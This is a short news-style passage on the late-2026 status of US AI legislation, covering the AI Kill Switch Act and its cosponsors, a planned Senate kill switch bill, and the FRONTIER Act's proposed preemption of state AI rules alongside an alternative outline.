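Neither bill had reached a vote by late November 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee. It had 12 cosponsors by 19 October, ten Democrats and two Republicans, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. Lieu wants the House to pass it before this Congress ends in early January, when he will join the leadership of the new Democratic majority. In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, was planning to introduce a separate kill switch bill. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch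 bill on Wednesday* that neither it nor two other AI bills had a timetable for a vote.

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would bar states from imposing their own duties on AI developers, such as audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead let states keep stricter laws, but Broadband Breakfast reports that no bill text had followed. Under the outline, a state could still regulate AI developers even if a later president stopped enforcing the federal law.
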